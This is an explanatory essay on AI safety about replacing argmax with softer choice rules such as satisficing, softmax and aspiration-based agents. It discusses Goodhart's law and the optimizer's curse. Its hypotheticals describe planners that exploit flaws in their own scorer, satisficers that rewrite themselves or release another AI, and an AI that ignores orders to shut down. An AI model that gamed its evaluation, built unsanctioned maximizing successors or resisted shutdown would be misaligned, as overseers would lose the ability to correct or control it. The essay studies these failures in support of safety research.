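# Does softening a planner's final choice reduce extreme optimization pressure?

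## What a planner does and why its top-scoring plan can be a bad one

A planner is a system that generates candidate plans, predicts what each would lead to, scores the predictions and picks one plan to carry out. A navigation app comparing routes to the airport is a planner, and so is a chess program that looks several moves ahead. A planner usually picks the candidate with the highest score. This rule is called argmax, after the mathematical notation for the input at which a function reaches its maximum. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, treats most optimization as some variant of argmax.

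No rule could beat argmax if every score were right, but scores are estimates, and picking the highest one tends to select a plan whose score is too high. The more plans a system can compare, the larger the overestimates it will find, which is why artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers worry about the rule. A capable enough planner might choose a plan that exploits a flaw in its scoring, or one that gathers power nobody meant it to have. One proposed remedy softens only the last step, so that the planner no longer automatically chooses the top-scoring plan. Whether that is a good idea depends on what is wrong with top-scoring plans.

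### Four parts and a shopping task

A planner has four parts. A candidate generator proposes plans. A predictive model, also called a world model, predicts the outcome of each one. A scorer gives each predicted outcome a numerical score. A final choice rule uses the scores to select the one plan the system will execute.

All four are easy to see in WebDreamer, a program that operates websites on a user's behalf, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* In their worked example, the program has to find a disk on a shopping site. The candidate generator is a language model that suggests several likely next actions and then removes the irrelevant ones, which leaves three: click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into a text box. The predictive model, also a language model, briefly describes how the page would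 change after each action, then generates a sensible follow-up action and describes its result. The scorer rates each simulated sequence as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages the ratings over several simulations. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8. The final choice rule is argmax, so the program clicks "Electronics" and repeats the process from the page that actually loads.

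WebDreamer predicts the results of its actions before acting because it cannot always undo them on a live website. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict and score outcomes, it completed 23.6 percent of the tasks in one test set and 37 percent in another, compared with 17.6 and 26 percent for a program that simply reacted to each page. Planners of this kind have since become more common. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys predictive models for websites, code, software tools and conversations, a field that has expanded rapidly since 2025. Taking the argmax over a handful of imagined futures is therefore a standard engineering method, and in ordinary use it works better than not planning.

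The 0.8 is one language model's rating of another language model's description of a page that nobody has loaded, while the user cares about whether the right disk turns up. A plan's proxy score is the number the planner assigns to it, and its true value is what it is worth to the people it serves. The two can differ because of errors in the predictive model or in the scorer. Li and colleagues report single-step prediction accuracy of about 99 percent in some simple text environments, but if errors at each step were independent, a 50-step prediction would be free of them only about 60 percent of the time.

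### The optimizer's curse

Suppose each plan's proxy score equals its true value plus a random error, and the errors average zero. The score of any plan named in advance is then right on average, but the winning plan's score is too high on average, because a plan is more likely to win when its error is positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They studied it in decision analysis, where analysts advise executives on investments and the chosen projects regularly turn out worse than the analysts predicted.

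The overestimate is easiest to calculate in the extreme case where all n plans are equally good and the scoring error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The winner is then the plan with the largest error, and its score exceeds its true value, on average, by the expected maximum of n draws from that distribution. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates exact values for small n. For large n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, an article on the largest values in normal samples, gives a good approximation, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

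| Plans compared | Average excess of the winner's score over its true value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The excess grows slowly, not quite doubling as the number of plans rises from a hundred to a million. It also becomes more predictable. By the same article's formula for the spread, the standard deviation of the winner's error falls from about 0.43 to about 0.25, so the winner among a million equally good plans is almost certain to be greatly overestimated.

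Real plans differ in value, which weakens the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were evenly spaced. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced the original figures, which were too optimistic because of a mistake in the simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the best option scores highest 73 percent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first published. When they are three standard deviations apart, the best option scores highest 98 percent of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.07.

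The standard remedy is a Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler proposed in 2006. One estimates in advance how widely true values vary and how noisy the scores are, then uses those estimates to pull each score towards the average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, mentions a 2007 article that used the same kind of analysis.

This correction often changes the forecast without changing the choice. Suppose the true values of 100 plans vary with standard deviation 1, and the scoring error also has standard deviation 1. The top-scoring plan scores about 3.5 above the average, but the best guess at its true value is only half of that, about 1.8 above the average. The planner badly overrates this plan, but it is still the best choice, because halving every score leaves their order unchanged. If the planner instead drew at random from the ten top-scoring plans, the true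 value of its choice would average about 1.2. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) states that when noise of this kind is the only problem, the option with the largest proxy score is still the best one to choose. The optimizer's curse alone therefore does not justify a softer choice.

The order can change when some scores are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject, gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, and that label is exact. The other nine labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Argmax takes the box labeled 60, but all nine noisy boxes hold 45 coins, so the box labeled 50 is the best choice. Softening the choice would not help here either, because the five highest labels are all on noisy boxes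 and a random draw from the top half always yields 45 coins. A scorer that accounts for how noisy each label is would help.

Such a scorer is hard to obtain. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the full Bayesian calculation is often intractable, and that its answer can be trusted only if its assumptions describe the real world well enough. A very wide search makes that condition harder to meet, because it tends to find plans for which those assumptions are wrong.

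### When the link breaks at the top

The optimizer's curse, as described so far, makes high scores a little less meaningful than they look. Beyond some point, a higher score may tell us nothing about how good a plan is, or may even indicate a worse plan. Such problems fall under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort these problems into four types. Regressional Goodhart is the optimizer's curse. Causal Goodhart is pushing on a proxy that does not cause the thing one wants, like carrying an umbrella to make it rain. The case for softer choice rules rests on the other two types, extremal and adversarial Goodhart.

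Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The relation may have been a simplification that fitted only ordinary cases. Or the world may work differently in extreme cases. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, which changes the relation between measured wind and damage where damage matters most. Garrabrant illustrates extremal Goodhart with height in basketball. Taller people are generally better at the game, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet.

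Garrabrant also gives a geometrical version, which the following numbers illustrate. Each possible plan is a point, with its proxy score on one axis and its true value on the other, both in standard deviations from the average. The two are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, except that no plan can lie more than 5 units from the centre. Among plans that score 3, the average true value is about 2.4, as expected from the correlation. But the highest possible score is 5, and the only point with that score has a true value of 0. A planner that samples more and more plans and always takes the top-scoring one will therefore improve for a long while, then decline towards a plan of average value. A random draw from the top 1 percent by score would do far better in the long run, with an average true value of about 2.1.

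Softening helps by a wide margin in this case, but it is hard to know when one is in this situation. Demski and Garrabrant stress that extremal failures may give little or no warning. Someone who tested the planner on a few hundred samples would see scores and values rising together and would have no reason to stop.

How bad the top-scoring plan can be also depends on how large the rare errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, meaning how quickly mistakes become less probable as they get larger. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimizing the proxy further stops helping the goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal. Discrepancies with long tails favour Goodhart's law. The growth in the table above was slow because the normal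 distribution has a very thin tail.

### The fooled grader

In adversarial Goodhart, an intelligent agent exploits the proxy. The familiar cases involve two parties, such as a regulator and the firms that game its rules. A planner can produce the same effect without an outside opponent, because a large enough space of plans contains some that happen to exploit flaws in the planner's own scorer.

A thought experiment from the AI alignment literature describes a boy whose mother wants him to work hard and behave well. Each day he chooses the plan that his mental model of her rates highest. While he is young, this leads him to do roughly what she wants. As he gets cleverer, he notices quirks in the ratings. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that keep him near the gym get slightly higher ratings than they deserve. Much later, when he can search through vastly more plans, he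 finds that scribbling certain signs on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees gets a rating of ten million, while good behaviour gets an 8 or a 9. Because he uses argmax, which selects the highest-rated plan, he chooses the scribbling.

The boy never has to deceive his actual mother or tamper with anything, because the flaw is in the function that scores his plans. He found it because his only task was to find the plan with the highest score. A better grader would not obviously fix this. Even if a panel of people thought about each plan for 5,000 years before rating it, the contents of some long plan might still derange them and make them give it a huge score. Rejecting suspicious plans amounts to writing a better scorer, which then has to withstand the same search.

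This problem is more serious when the planner searches more widely. Someone choosing among three projects for next month may pick the wrong one because of a bad mood, but can recover from the mistake. WebDreamer compares only a few clicks. The concern is stronger when a planner can search through long sequences of actions in an open-ended world, though critics have raised two fair objections even there. The first is that a careful evaluator could give no rating to plans it cannot rate safely, but nobody has shown how to build an evaluator that detects its own limits across an unrestricted space of plans. The second is that a plan with a mistakenly high score need not be dangerous, since most nonsense is harmless. Answering this objection requires a separate reason to think that high-scoring mistakes lean towards harmful plans.

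Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as optimization gets stronger, the four failures tend to appear in roughly this order: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A planner can therefore pass every test at one level of optimization and still fail at the next level up.

### How hard a rule selects

The strength of optimization can be measured by how far a choice rule departs from a base distribution, which is the distribution of plans from which selection begins, such as the plans a person might try. Three quantities describe this departure.

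Bits of selection count how many times one has to halve the set of options to get down to the chosen ones. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) takes the fraction of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved and calculates the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the second best of eight outcomes earns log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. A plan from the top 1 percent takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, and the best of a million takes about 19.9. Bits measure rarity, not quality. The post *How to measure optimisation power* objects that a solution might be thousands of bits harder to find than a human's and only slightly better.

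A plan's density ratio is the probability that the rule picks it, divided by its probability under the base distribution. A rule that draws evenly from the top 1 percent makes each plan there 1/0.01 = 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Argmax over a million equally likely plans makes the winner a million times as likely. Capping the ratio limits how much a rule can raise the chance of a rare disaster. If a certain kind of harmful plan has one chance in a million under the base distribution and no density ratio exceeds 100, its chance under the rule is at most one in ten thousand.

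Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the same information over the plans a rule might pick. If the rule picks plan x with probability p(x) and the base distribution gives it probability b(x), the KL divergence is the sum over all plans of p(x) log₂(p(x)/b(x)). For the even draw from the top 1 percent, p(x)/b(x) is 100 for every plan that can be picked, so the average is again log₂(100), about 6.6 bits.

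The agreement in that example is misleading, because the average can be small even when one plan's ratio is large. Suppose a planner picks at random from a million equally likely plans 99 percent of the time and takes the top-scoring plan otherwise. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is only about 0.12 bits, less than a fiftieth of the figure for the top-1-percent rule, but the top-scoring plan is about 10,000 times likelier than under the base distribution. If that plan is the equivalent of the scribbles on the blackboard, the planner will still choose it about 1 percent of the time.

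Three softened rules have received most of the attention. A satisficer accepts any plan whose score reaches a set threshold. Softmax picks each plan with probability proportional to the exponential of its score divided by a number called the temperature, so higher-scoring plans are more likely to be picked but none is certain to be. A q-quantilizer draws a plan at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by proxy score. All three replace argmax but leave the candidate generator, the predictive model and the scorer unchanged, so the faults in those parts remain. Does changing only the final choice make a planner safer, and under what conditions?

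## Accepting a plan that is good enough

The simplest way to soften a planner's final choice is satisficing, which means accepting a plan that is good enough instead of insisting on the best one. The economist Herbert Simon proposed the idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) to describe how people decide when they lack the information and computing power to compare every option. "Satisficing" now covers three different rules, which remove different amounts of optimization pressure.

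### Three rules with one name

Simon's decision-maker has an aspiration level, the point at which an outcome counts as satisfactory. He examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. The main example is a homeowner who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. A seller who would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 can still reasonably treat both as satisfactory, because offers often arrive one after another and he has to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. Settling can also save a lot of work. Simon tried a similar method on two chess positions, looking for a clearly good line of play instead of the best one. Sixteen moves allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, and he had to examine fewer than 100. The following year he began to use the verb "satisfice" for this.

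Stopping at a threshold can even be the best policy. In an appendix, Simon shows that the ideal acceptance price on any day equals the price the seller can expect to get by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must accept one by the third day. On the third day he accepts any offer, and the average offer is $15,000. On the second day he should refuse anything below $15,000, and on the first day anything below $16,250. A seller who does not know how offers are distributed cannot do this calculation, so he starts high and adjusts his price as offers come in.

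The other two rules drop the one-at-a-time search. Under a random draw, the planner scores every plan and picks at random among those that reach the threshold. Under a capped utility, the planner maximizes expected utility as usual, but results above the threshold count no more than results at it. To see how much the three rules differ, suppose a planner selling a house would think of four plans, in the order below, and each plan either sells the house at the stated price or brings in nothing.

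| Plan | Price | Chance of a sale | Expected price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a sign in the yard | $14,000 | 95% | $13,300 |
| Hire a local agent | $17,000 | 90% | $15,300 |
| Hold an auction | $25,000 | 70% | $17,500 |
| Spread false rumours about rival houses | $16,000 | 99% | $15,840 |

Suppose the threshold is an expected price of $15,000. Under Simon's rule, the planner rejects the yard sign, hires the local agent and stops searching, so it never thinks of the rumours. The random draw limits only the final choice, so the planner still has to think of all four plans and score them, and it then spreads the rumours one time in three.

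The capped planner spreads the rumours every time. If $15,000 or more counts as 1 and anything less as 0, a plan's expected utility is its chance of bringing in at least $15,000, and the rumours have the best chance. An ordinary maximizer of expected price would have held the auction. With the cap, the planner no longer seeks a higher price and optimizes only for certainty. Given more plans to compare, it would choose a 99.9 percent chance over a 99 percent one. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gives the example of an agent with a capped interest in paperclips that obsessively counts the ones it already has.

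A threshold on the expected score has the opposite weakness, because a gamble with a tiny chance of a huge score can meet it. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagines an agent whose plan must produce at least nine paperclips in expectation. A gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of ten, so it meets the threshold. An agent that counts at most nine paperclips in any outcome would reject the gamble and make nine.

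How much Simon's rule softens a planner depends on the candidate generator and the threshold. If the planner draws plans independently from a base distribution and one in 100 is good enough, accepting the first good enough plan makes each such plan 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. That is 6.6 bits of selection, the same as drawing at random from the top 1 percent, which is why some researchers treat quantilizers as a formal version of satisficing. If only one plan in a million is good enough, the rule applies 19.9 bits of selection. Simon suggested that a person's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. This is sensible for someone selling a house, but a planner that adjusted its threshold this way and could examine millions of plans a second would raise the threshold until it accepted only plans close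 to the best.

### Whether it can be rational to settle for less

Simon's people settle because searching further takes too much effort or is impossible. Philosophers have also asked whether it can be rational to reject a better option that is readily available. In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, Michael Slote argues that a rational person may seek less than the best for herself, at a single moment or over a whole life, and may sometimes even reject what would be better for her. He admits that this view will seem bizarre at first because the philosophical tradition has opposed it so uniformly.

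Philip Pettit took a more cautious line in his half of the symposium *Satisficing consequentialism* (Pettit and Slote, 1984). Consequentialism judges actions by how good their results are, and people usually assume that it requires the best result. He argues that a consequentialist can have good, though not conclusive, reasons to adopt a policy of satisficing, but that the policy is irrational for anyone without such a reason.

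A planner with an unreliable scorer easily meets Pettit's condition. Its top-scoring plan may not be its best, so its builders have a reason to pass over that plan even if they would never knowingly choose a worse result. They can do this without accepting Slote's more radical view. They still need a rule that permits the right plans, and philosophers have identified a difficulty with this.

In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) considers several versions of the moral theory and finds that each permits people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose an outcome worth 100 is good enough, and an outcome worth 150 will come about if nobody interferes. A theory that requires only 100 lets someone interfere to reduce the outcome to 100. Some defenders reply that people may fall short of the best only when the best would require a personal sacrifice,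 but Bradley argues that this does not save the theory. A threshold for adequate results does not limit what an agent does to reach it, so a planner that uses one could still choose plans much stranger than spoiling a good outcome.

### Would a satisficer build a maximizer?

In Armstrong's 2011 argument, a satisficer is an agent that only needs its expected utility to reach a set threshold. If the threshold is nine paperclips, a 90 percent chance of having made ten is enough. Armstrong argued that if such an agent can rewrite its own code, one plan that could meet the threshold is to turn itself into a maximizer.

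The argument starts from a comparison. Let U be the utility function and E the expected value. Then

E(U, given an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U),

because a maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes does not. A commenter objected that a satisficer might do well by being careful, for instance by declining lottery tickets that are worth buying on average. Armstrong replied that such caution is exactly what makes it worse at maximizing expected utility. The comparison is sound if the two agents are equally able and nobody punishes maximizers for being maximizers, an exception that he allows for.

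Now suppose the satisficer has a strategy that would meet its target. It could instead become a maximizer, which could carry out the same strategy if it found nothing better. This step holds too, so becoming a maximizer is one of the adequate plans. Armstrong adds that the original strategy may be complicated, while a self-improving agent can easily rewrite itself, so rewriting is the easier option. He concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless very good programming rules this out.

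The weak point is the word "easier". A satisficer, as Armstrong defines it, has no preference among adequate plans, so an easy plan has no advantage unless some further rule gives it one. Under Simon's rule, ease matters only if the candidate generator proposes easy plans early, and then it will also propose easy ordinary plans early. The planner with a house to sell hires the local agent before it considers rewriting itself. If the planner instead picks an adequate plan at random, the chance of a rewrite is the share of adequate plans that include one. A planner with a capped utility has nothing to gain from rewriting itself, since it already maximizes that utility, as Armstrong agrees in the discussion below his post.

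A satisficer, then, does not necessarily build a maximizer just because a maximizer would meet the threshold. In some situations, though, the satisficer cannot meet the threshold without changing itself. A commenter named BruceyB describes a game-show contestant, Sally, whose target is an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine because it is good enough, so her expected result is 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for the ten and expect nine, so she rewrites herself as one before the toss.

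Less ambitious thresholds can cause the same problem. Sally's target of nine is the highest expectation anyone could reach in this game, but if the second prize were 100 paperclips, a maximizer would expect 54, and Sally would still accept the first offer and expect 8.5. The cause is that she judges each move separately. If she could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, "refuse the first offer" would meet her target and she would not have to rewrite herself. Even if she did have to, raising her threshold to ten would be enough. Armstrong added the example to his post as support, but it supports a narrower conclusion, that a satisficer that cannot commit to a plan has a reason to become something else.

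An obvious fix is to require that the agent's expected utility never later fall below the threshold. Armstrong points out that an agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, since no new information could then lower its expected utility.

A weaker form of his warning still holds, because a threshold rule doesn't exclude dangerous plans, including ones that involve no rewriting. Another commenter notes that building a helper to gather resources is often a simple and effective way to get enough of something, and the helper may keep gathering after its maker is satisfied. How often a satisficer would choose such a plan depends on how many of the adequate plans are like this.

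One argument is that most plans that reach the threshold could be dangerous, at least when the threshold is high and the planner draws evenly from everything above it. Suppose a plan consists of 100 actions with ten options for each, and only plans that fool the scorer can reach the threshold. One way to fool it directly takes 40 particular actions. Another takes only 30, because it begins by building a second AI system that does the rest. The remaining actions can be anything, so 10⁶⁰ plans fool the scorer directly and 10⁷⁰ do it by releasing a new AI system. A random draw from these plans would almost always release the new system. Capping the scores does not help, since a plan that fools the scorer can still get the same top score as a good plan.

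These numbers are invented, and the argument is weaker when the threshold is modest, because short, ordinary plans then also leave many actions free. It also depends on every sequence of actions being equally likely. A planner that draws from the plans a person might try would seldom come across the second AI system. Still, random choice is only as safe as the set it draws from. A theorem about power-seeking extends a related worry to satisficers in general.

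### Aiming at a range

If any plan meets a satisficer's minimum score, the plan that maximizes the score does too. One response is to add an upper limit. SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents with goals it calls aspirations, which are to make the expected amount of something equal a given value or fall within a given range. For example, an agent that should bring home about three apples fails if its plan is expected to bring home three million.

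The design assumes a predictive model with a finite number of situations, in which the agent never returns to a situation it has left. For each situation and action, the agent first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. SatisfIA's example is a shopping trip. The agent can stay at home, walk to a market, or take public transport there. Walking always works, while public transport gets the agent there in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise leaves it with nothing. At the market, it buys one or two packs of three apples. Walking can therefore yield an expected three to six apples, public transport two to four, and staying at home none.

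If the target is one apple, no single action gives exactly that number in expectation, so the agent chooses randomly between an action that falls short and one that overshoots. Staying at home yields zero apples and taking public transport yields at least two, so the agent tosses a coin to choose between them. If the target is three apples, the agent has more freedom, because walking and taking public transport can both yield three in expectation.

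After acting, the agent has to pass the target on to its next decision, keeping it at the same relative position within the range now possible. If it chose public transport with a target of three, the target was in the middle of the range from two to four. If it then reaches the market, the range becomes three to six, so the new target is the midpoint, 4.5, and the agent tosses a coin between one pack and two. If it misses the market, the target becomes zero. The average over both cases is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3, as intended.

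SatisfIA proves that this always works if the predictive model is correct and the original target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals. The proof works backwards from the last decision and shows that mixing and rescaling keep the expected total on target at each step. The same proof covers a target range, as long as no action receives a wider range than the situation in which it is taken. The project prefers ranges because hitting an exact number requires a very precisely tuned policy, which may be unusual in other ways too.

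The guarantee covers only the average. In the shopping example, public transport leads to zero, three or six apples with equal probability, whereas walking leads to exactly three, and both count as complete success. SatisfIA gives a worse example: an agent that has to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature could hit the right average by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Whether an aspiration makes a planner safer therefore depends on how the planner chooses among the policies that meet it. Usually only one or a few policies maximize a score, but many hit a moderate target, and the agent can choose among those based on safety.

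In another example, the simplest safety rules worked badly. An agent has a week to end up with fourteen apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. When one rule told it to avoid targets near the edge of what was possible, it harvested the maximum on each of the first two days. When another told it to avoid extreme amounts on any one day, it did nothing for four days and then had to harvest six on each of the last two. With the rules combined, it still harvested six apples on the first day. SatisfIA attributes these failures to rules that look only one step ahead, and proposes metrics that take later steps into account. One, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. An agent that keeps this number low avoids situations in which a malfunction or a deliberate attempt could cause chaos.

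The project suggests that the agent use these measures to favour safer actions but still choose with a good deal of randomness. It does not recommend strictly minimizing any of them, because a list of safety criteria can have gaps like any other objective.

### What the proofs and tests cover

Most tasks involve more than one quantity. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Heitzig's group, extends the method to several at once. In its example, an agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any mixture, for at most one euro each. The target is now a region in a space with one dimension per quantity. A target can also limit probabilities, for instance by requiring at least a 90 percent chance of a desired event and at most a 1 percent chance of an undesired one.

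With several quantities, the set of achievable expectations can have a complicated shape, so the agent works with a simpler shape inside it, which is a triangle for two quantities and a tetrahedron for three. Each corner is the result of following one fixed reference policy. At every step the agent picks one action freely, using whatever safety criteria it has, and also picks correcting actions that would pull the result back towards the corners. For each of these actions, it shifts the target region, and shrinks it if necessary, until the region fits within what that action can achieve. It then calculates probabilities for these actions that keep the overall expectation within the original region while making the free choice as likely as possible.

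Dima and colleagues prove that the resulting policy meets any achievable target, again provided the predictive model is correct. They also prove that each decision takes little computation, which grows in proportion to the number of actions and does not depend on the number of situations. They could not prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies. In numerical experiments on small, randomly generated decision trees with two actions at each step, the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities, and they conjecture that this holds more widely. For a single quantity, preliminary experiments suggest that an agent could learn the reference policies by trial and error instead of calculating them from a model. The paper tests whether the method is practical to run, but not whether agents built this way do less harm.

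There is some reason to expect a moderate target to reduce extreme optimization pressure. The boy scribbled on the blackboard because doing so scored ten million, which would miss a target of eight to nine. Ordinary plans can also meet a moderate target, so the planner doesn't need to search for flaws in its scorer. Dima and colleagues add that an action drawn at random from the adequate ones is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. The counting argument above shows how that can fail for whole plans and a high threshold, but the argument is much weaker when most qualifying plans are ordinary. A target for the average score still allows a small chance of an extreme result, though. A one-in-a-hundred-million chance of a plan that scores ten million adds only 0.1 to the expected score, which can easily stay between eight and nine. Preventing this takes a further criterion, such as a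 preference for plans whose results vary little.

The ceiling also blocks part of Armstrong's argument, because handing the task to a maximizer would push the expected total above the acceptable range. An agent could still build a machine that maximizes something else, such as the probability of ending up with exactly three apples, while keeping the expected total within that range. The SatisfIA project acknowledges that its agents might outsource maximization in a similar way. A rule against causing other agents to maximize might prevent this, but as of 2024 the project had left the problem outside its scope.

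## Sampling plans in proportion to their scores

A satisficer ignores how far a plan's score lies above the threshold, whereas softmax turns scores into odds, so higher-scoring plans are more likely to be chosen. Machine learning engineers often use softmax to keep a learning system trying options it may have underrated. The hope in using it for safety is that a mistakenly high score will raise a bad plan's chances without guaranteeing its selection. How much the score raises them depends on the temperature.

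### The formula

Let s(x) be the proxy score of plan x and T the temperature. Softmax picks x with probability

p(x) = exp(s(x)/T) / Σ exp(s(y)/T),

where the sum runs over all the candidate plans y and makes the probabilities add up to 1. A more general version also takes account of how likely each plan was under a base distribution b:

p(x) = b(x) exp(s(x)/T) / Z, where Z = Σ b(y) exp(s(y)/T).

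The simpler formula applies when b gives every candidate the same probability. As the temperature approaches zero, softmax becomes argmax over the plans with nonzero probability under b. In the limit of infinite temperature, the scores no longer affect the choice, and softmax samples from b.

If two plans have scores of 10 and 30 and equal base probabilities, the second is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as the first at temperature 1. At temperature 20, it is only e, or about 2.7, times as likely, so softmax picks it 73 percent of the time. Scores of 1,010 and 1,030 would give the same probabilities at either temperature, because only the difference matters. With scores of 100 and 300, the 73 percent result would require a temperature of 200. One therefore can't tell how soft a planner is from its temperature without knowing the scale of its scores.

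### One extreme plan in a crowd

Suppose a million ordinary plans have the same score, one extreme plan scores higher by L, and the base distribution gives every plan the same probability. At temperature T, the odds of sampling the extreme plan rather than any of the ordinary ones are exp(L/T) to a million.

| Lead of the extreme plan, in temperatures | Chance that softmax picks it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.015% |
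| 10 | 2.2% |
| 13.8 | 50% |
| 18 | 98.5% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

When the top plan's score lead is 5 times the temperature, the planner almost always picks an ordinary plan, and at 20 times it almost never does. The two outcomes are equally likely when the lead is about 13.8 times the temperature, which is the natural logarithm of a million, the number of ordinary plans. Adding more ordinary plans helps only slowly, since a billion would raise this break-even point to just 20.7.

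### A bound that needs bounded scores

If scores cannot go outside a fixed range, softmax limits how much likelier any plan can become. Let m be the lowest possible score and m + R the highest. For any plan, exp(s(x)/T) is at most exp((m + R)/T). Z is an average of such terms over the base distribution, so it is at least exp(m/T). Dividing one by the other gives

p(x)/b(x) ≤ exp(R/T).

A planner that scores plans from 0 to 1 and has a temperature of 0.217 therefore makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The same limit holds for any group of plans, so a very rare kind of harmful plan stays rare even if the scorer gives every plan of that kind a 1.

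This safety lowers the average score. If the base distribution spreads scores evenly between 0 and 1, this planner's choice scores 0.79 on average, while a random draw from the top 1 percent averages 0.995 under the same cap of 100. In this case, softmax makes no plan more than about 4.7 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. It comes close to the cap only if nearly all the other plans score close to 0.

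Without a highest possible score, there is no R and no bound. If one plan's score keeps rising while the others stay fixed, its probability approaches 1 at any temperature. The boy in the blackboard example scored his ordinary plans 8 or 9 and the scribbling ten million. If he had a million ordinary plans, he would need a temperature of about 1.1 million to bring the chance of scribbling down to 1 percent. A plan with a score of 9 would then be only about 1.000001 times as likely as one with a score of 8, so he would be choosing among his ordinary plans almost at random.

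Clipping every score to between 0 and 10 would restore the bound, although the boy would still be unable to tell the scribbling from a plan that deserved a 10. At temperature 1, the chance of scribbling would be at most 2.2 percent, or about 7 in a million if the ordinary plans all scored 8.

The distribution of scores also matters when none of them is absurd. Among a million plans with normally distributed scores of standard deviation 1, softmax at temperature 1 picks the top-scoring plan less than once in 10,000 choices. If instead the chance of a score above s falls only as 1/s², the top score averages about 1,770 and the second-highest about 890, so even at temperature 10 softmax nearly always picks the top-scoring plan.

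### Whether softmax changes the case for danger

In an online discussion of argmax planning, the computer engineer Wei Dai remarked that an AI that gave up argmax would lose a fair competition with an equally capable one that used it. The blogger Jacob Cannell replied that nobody will build useful general AI on argmax, because estimates of value in the far future are so uncertain that argmax would just select noise. He argued that handling the uncertainty correctly leads to something more like softmax.

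Dai asked which arguments that AI is dangerous would fail if softmax replaced argmax. He imagined an AI that has a flawed goal, quickly becomes superintelligent, and ignores orders to shut down. The AI expects vastly more value from staying on than from shutting down, so softmax gives staying on a probability close to 1.

Cannell objected that this example assumes failure from the start. He was disputing a different claim, that planning further ahead and more precisely magnifies any slight error in the goal until it causes a catastrophe. In his view, uncertainty compounds with time, so planners with slightly different goals all end up seeking empowerment, the ability to reach many possible futures. Small errors in the goal therefore make little difference. Dai read the explanation Cannell had linked to and still did not see why replacing argmax with softmax would make the original argument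 fail.

Dai is right about the choice rule. When two options' scores differ by five times the temperature, softmax picks the better-scoring one 99.3 percent of the time. Uncertainty about the far future should be handled in the scorer, where it may well narrow the gap between two distant outcomes. But it doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between staying on and shutting down, and Cannell's own argument suggests that it won't, because a machine that is off can reach hardly any futures. Mathematical results on power-seeking also apply to agents that choose by softmax.

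Cannell's argument is more reassuring if the AI seeks power for people instead of for itself. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he observes that people with very different values would all like more health, wealth and options. He concludes that a safe AI could empower people without a detailed model of what they value. He acknowledges that this convergence also has a drawback, because a selfish AI and an altruistic one might speak and act alike. Even if his proposal works, the safety would come from whom the AI empowers, which softmax does not determine.

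Two other commenters discussed a planner that applies softmax to whole possible histories of the world. One thought the design unworkable because its scorer would have to avoid being fooled by any history the planner might consider. The other pointed out that some predictive models allow a planner to sample histories efficiently without listing them all. But this commenter also expected a better predictive model to make the planner better at finding both good plans and plans that fool the scorer.

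### Softmax as a defence against an adversary

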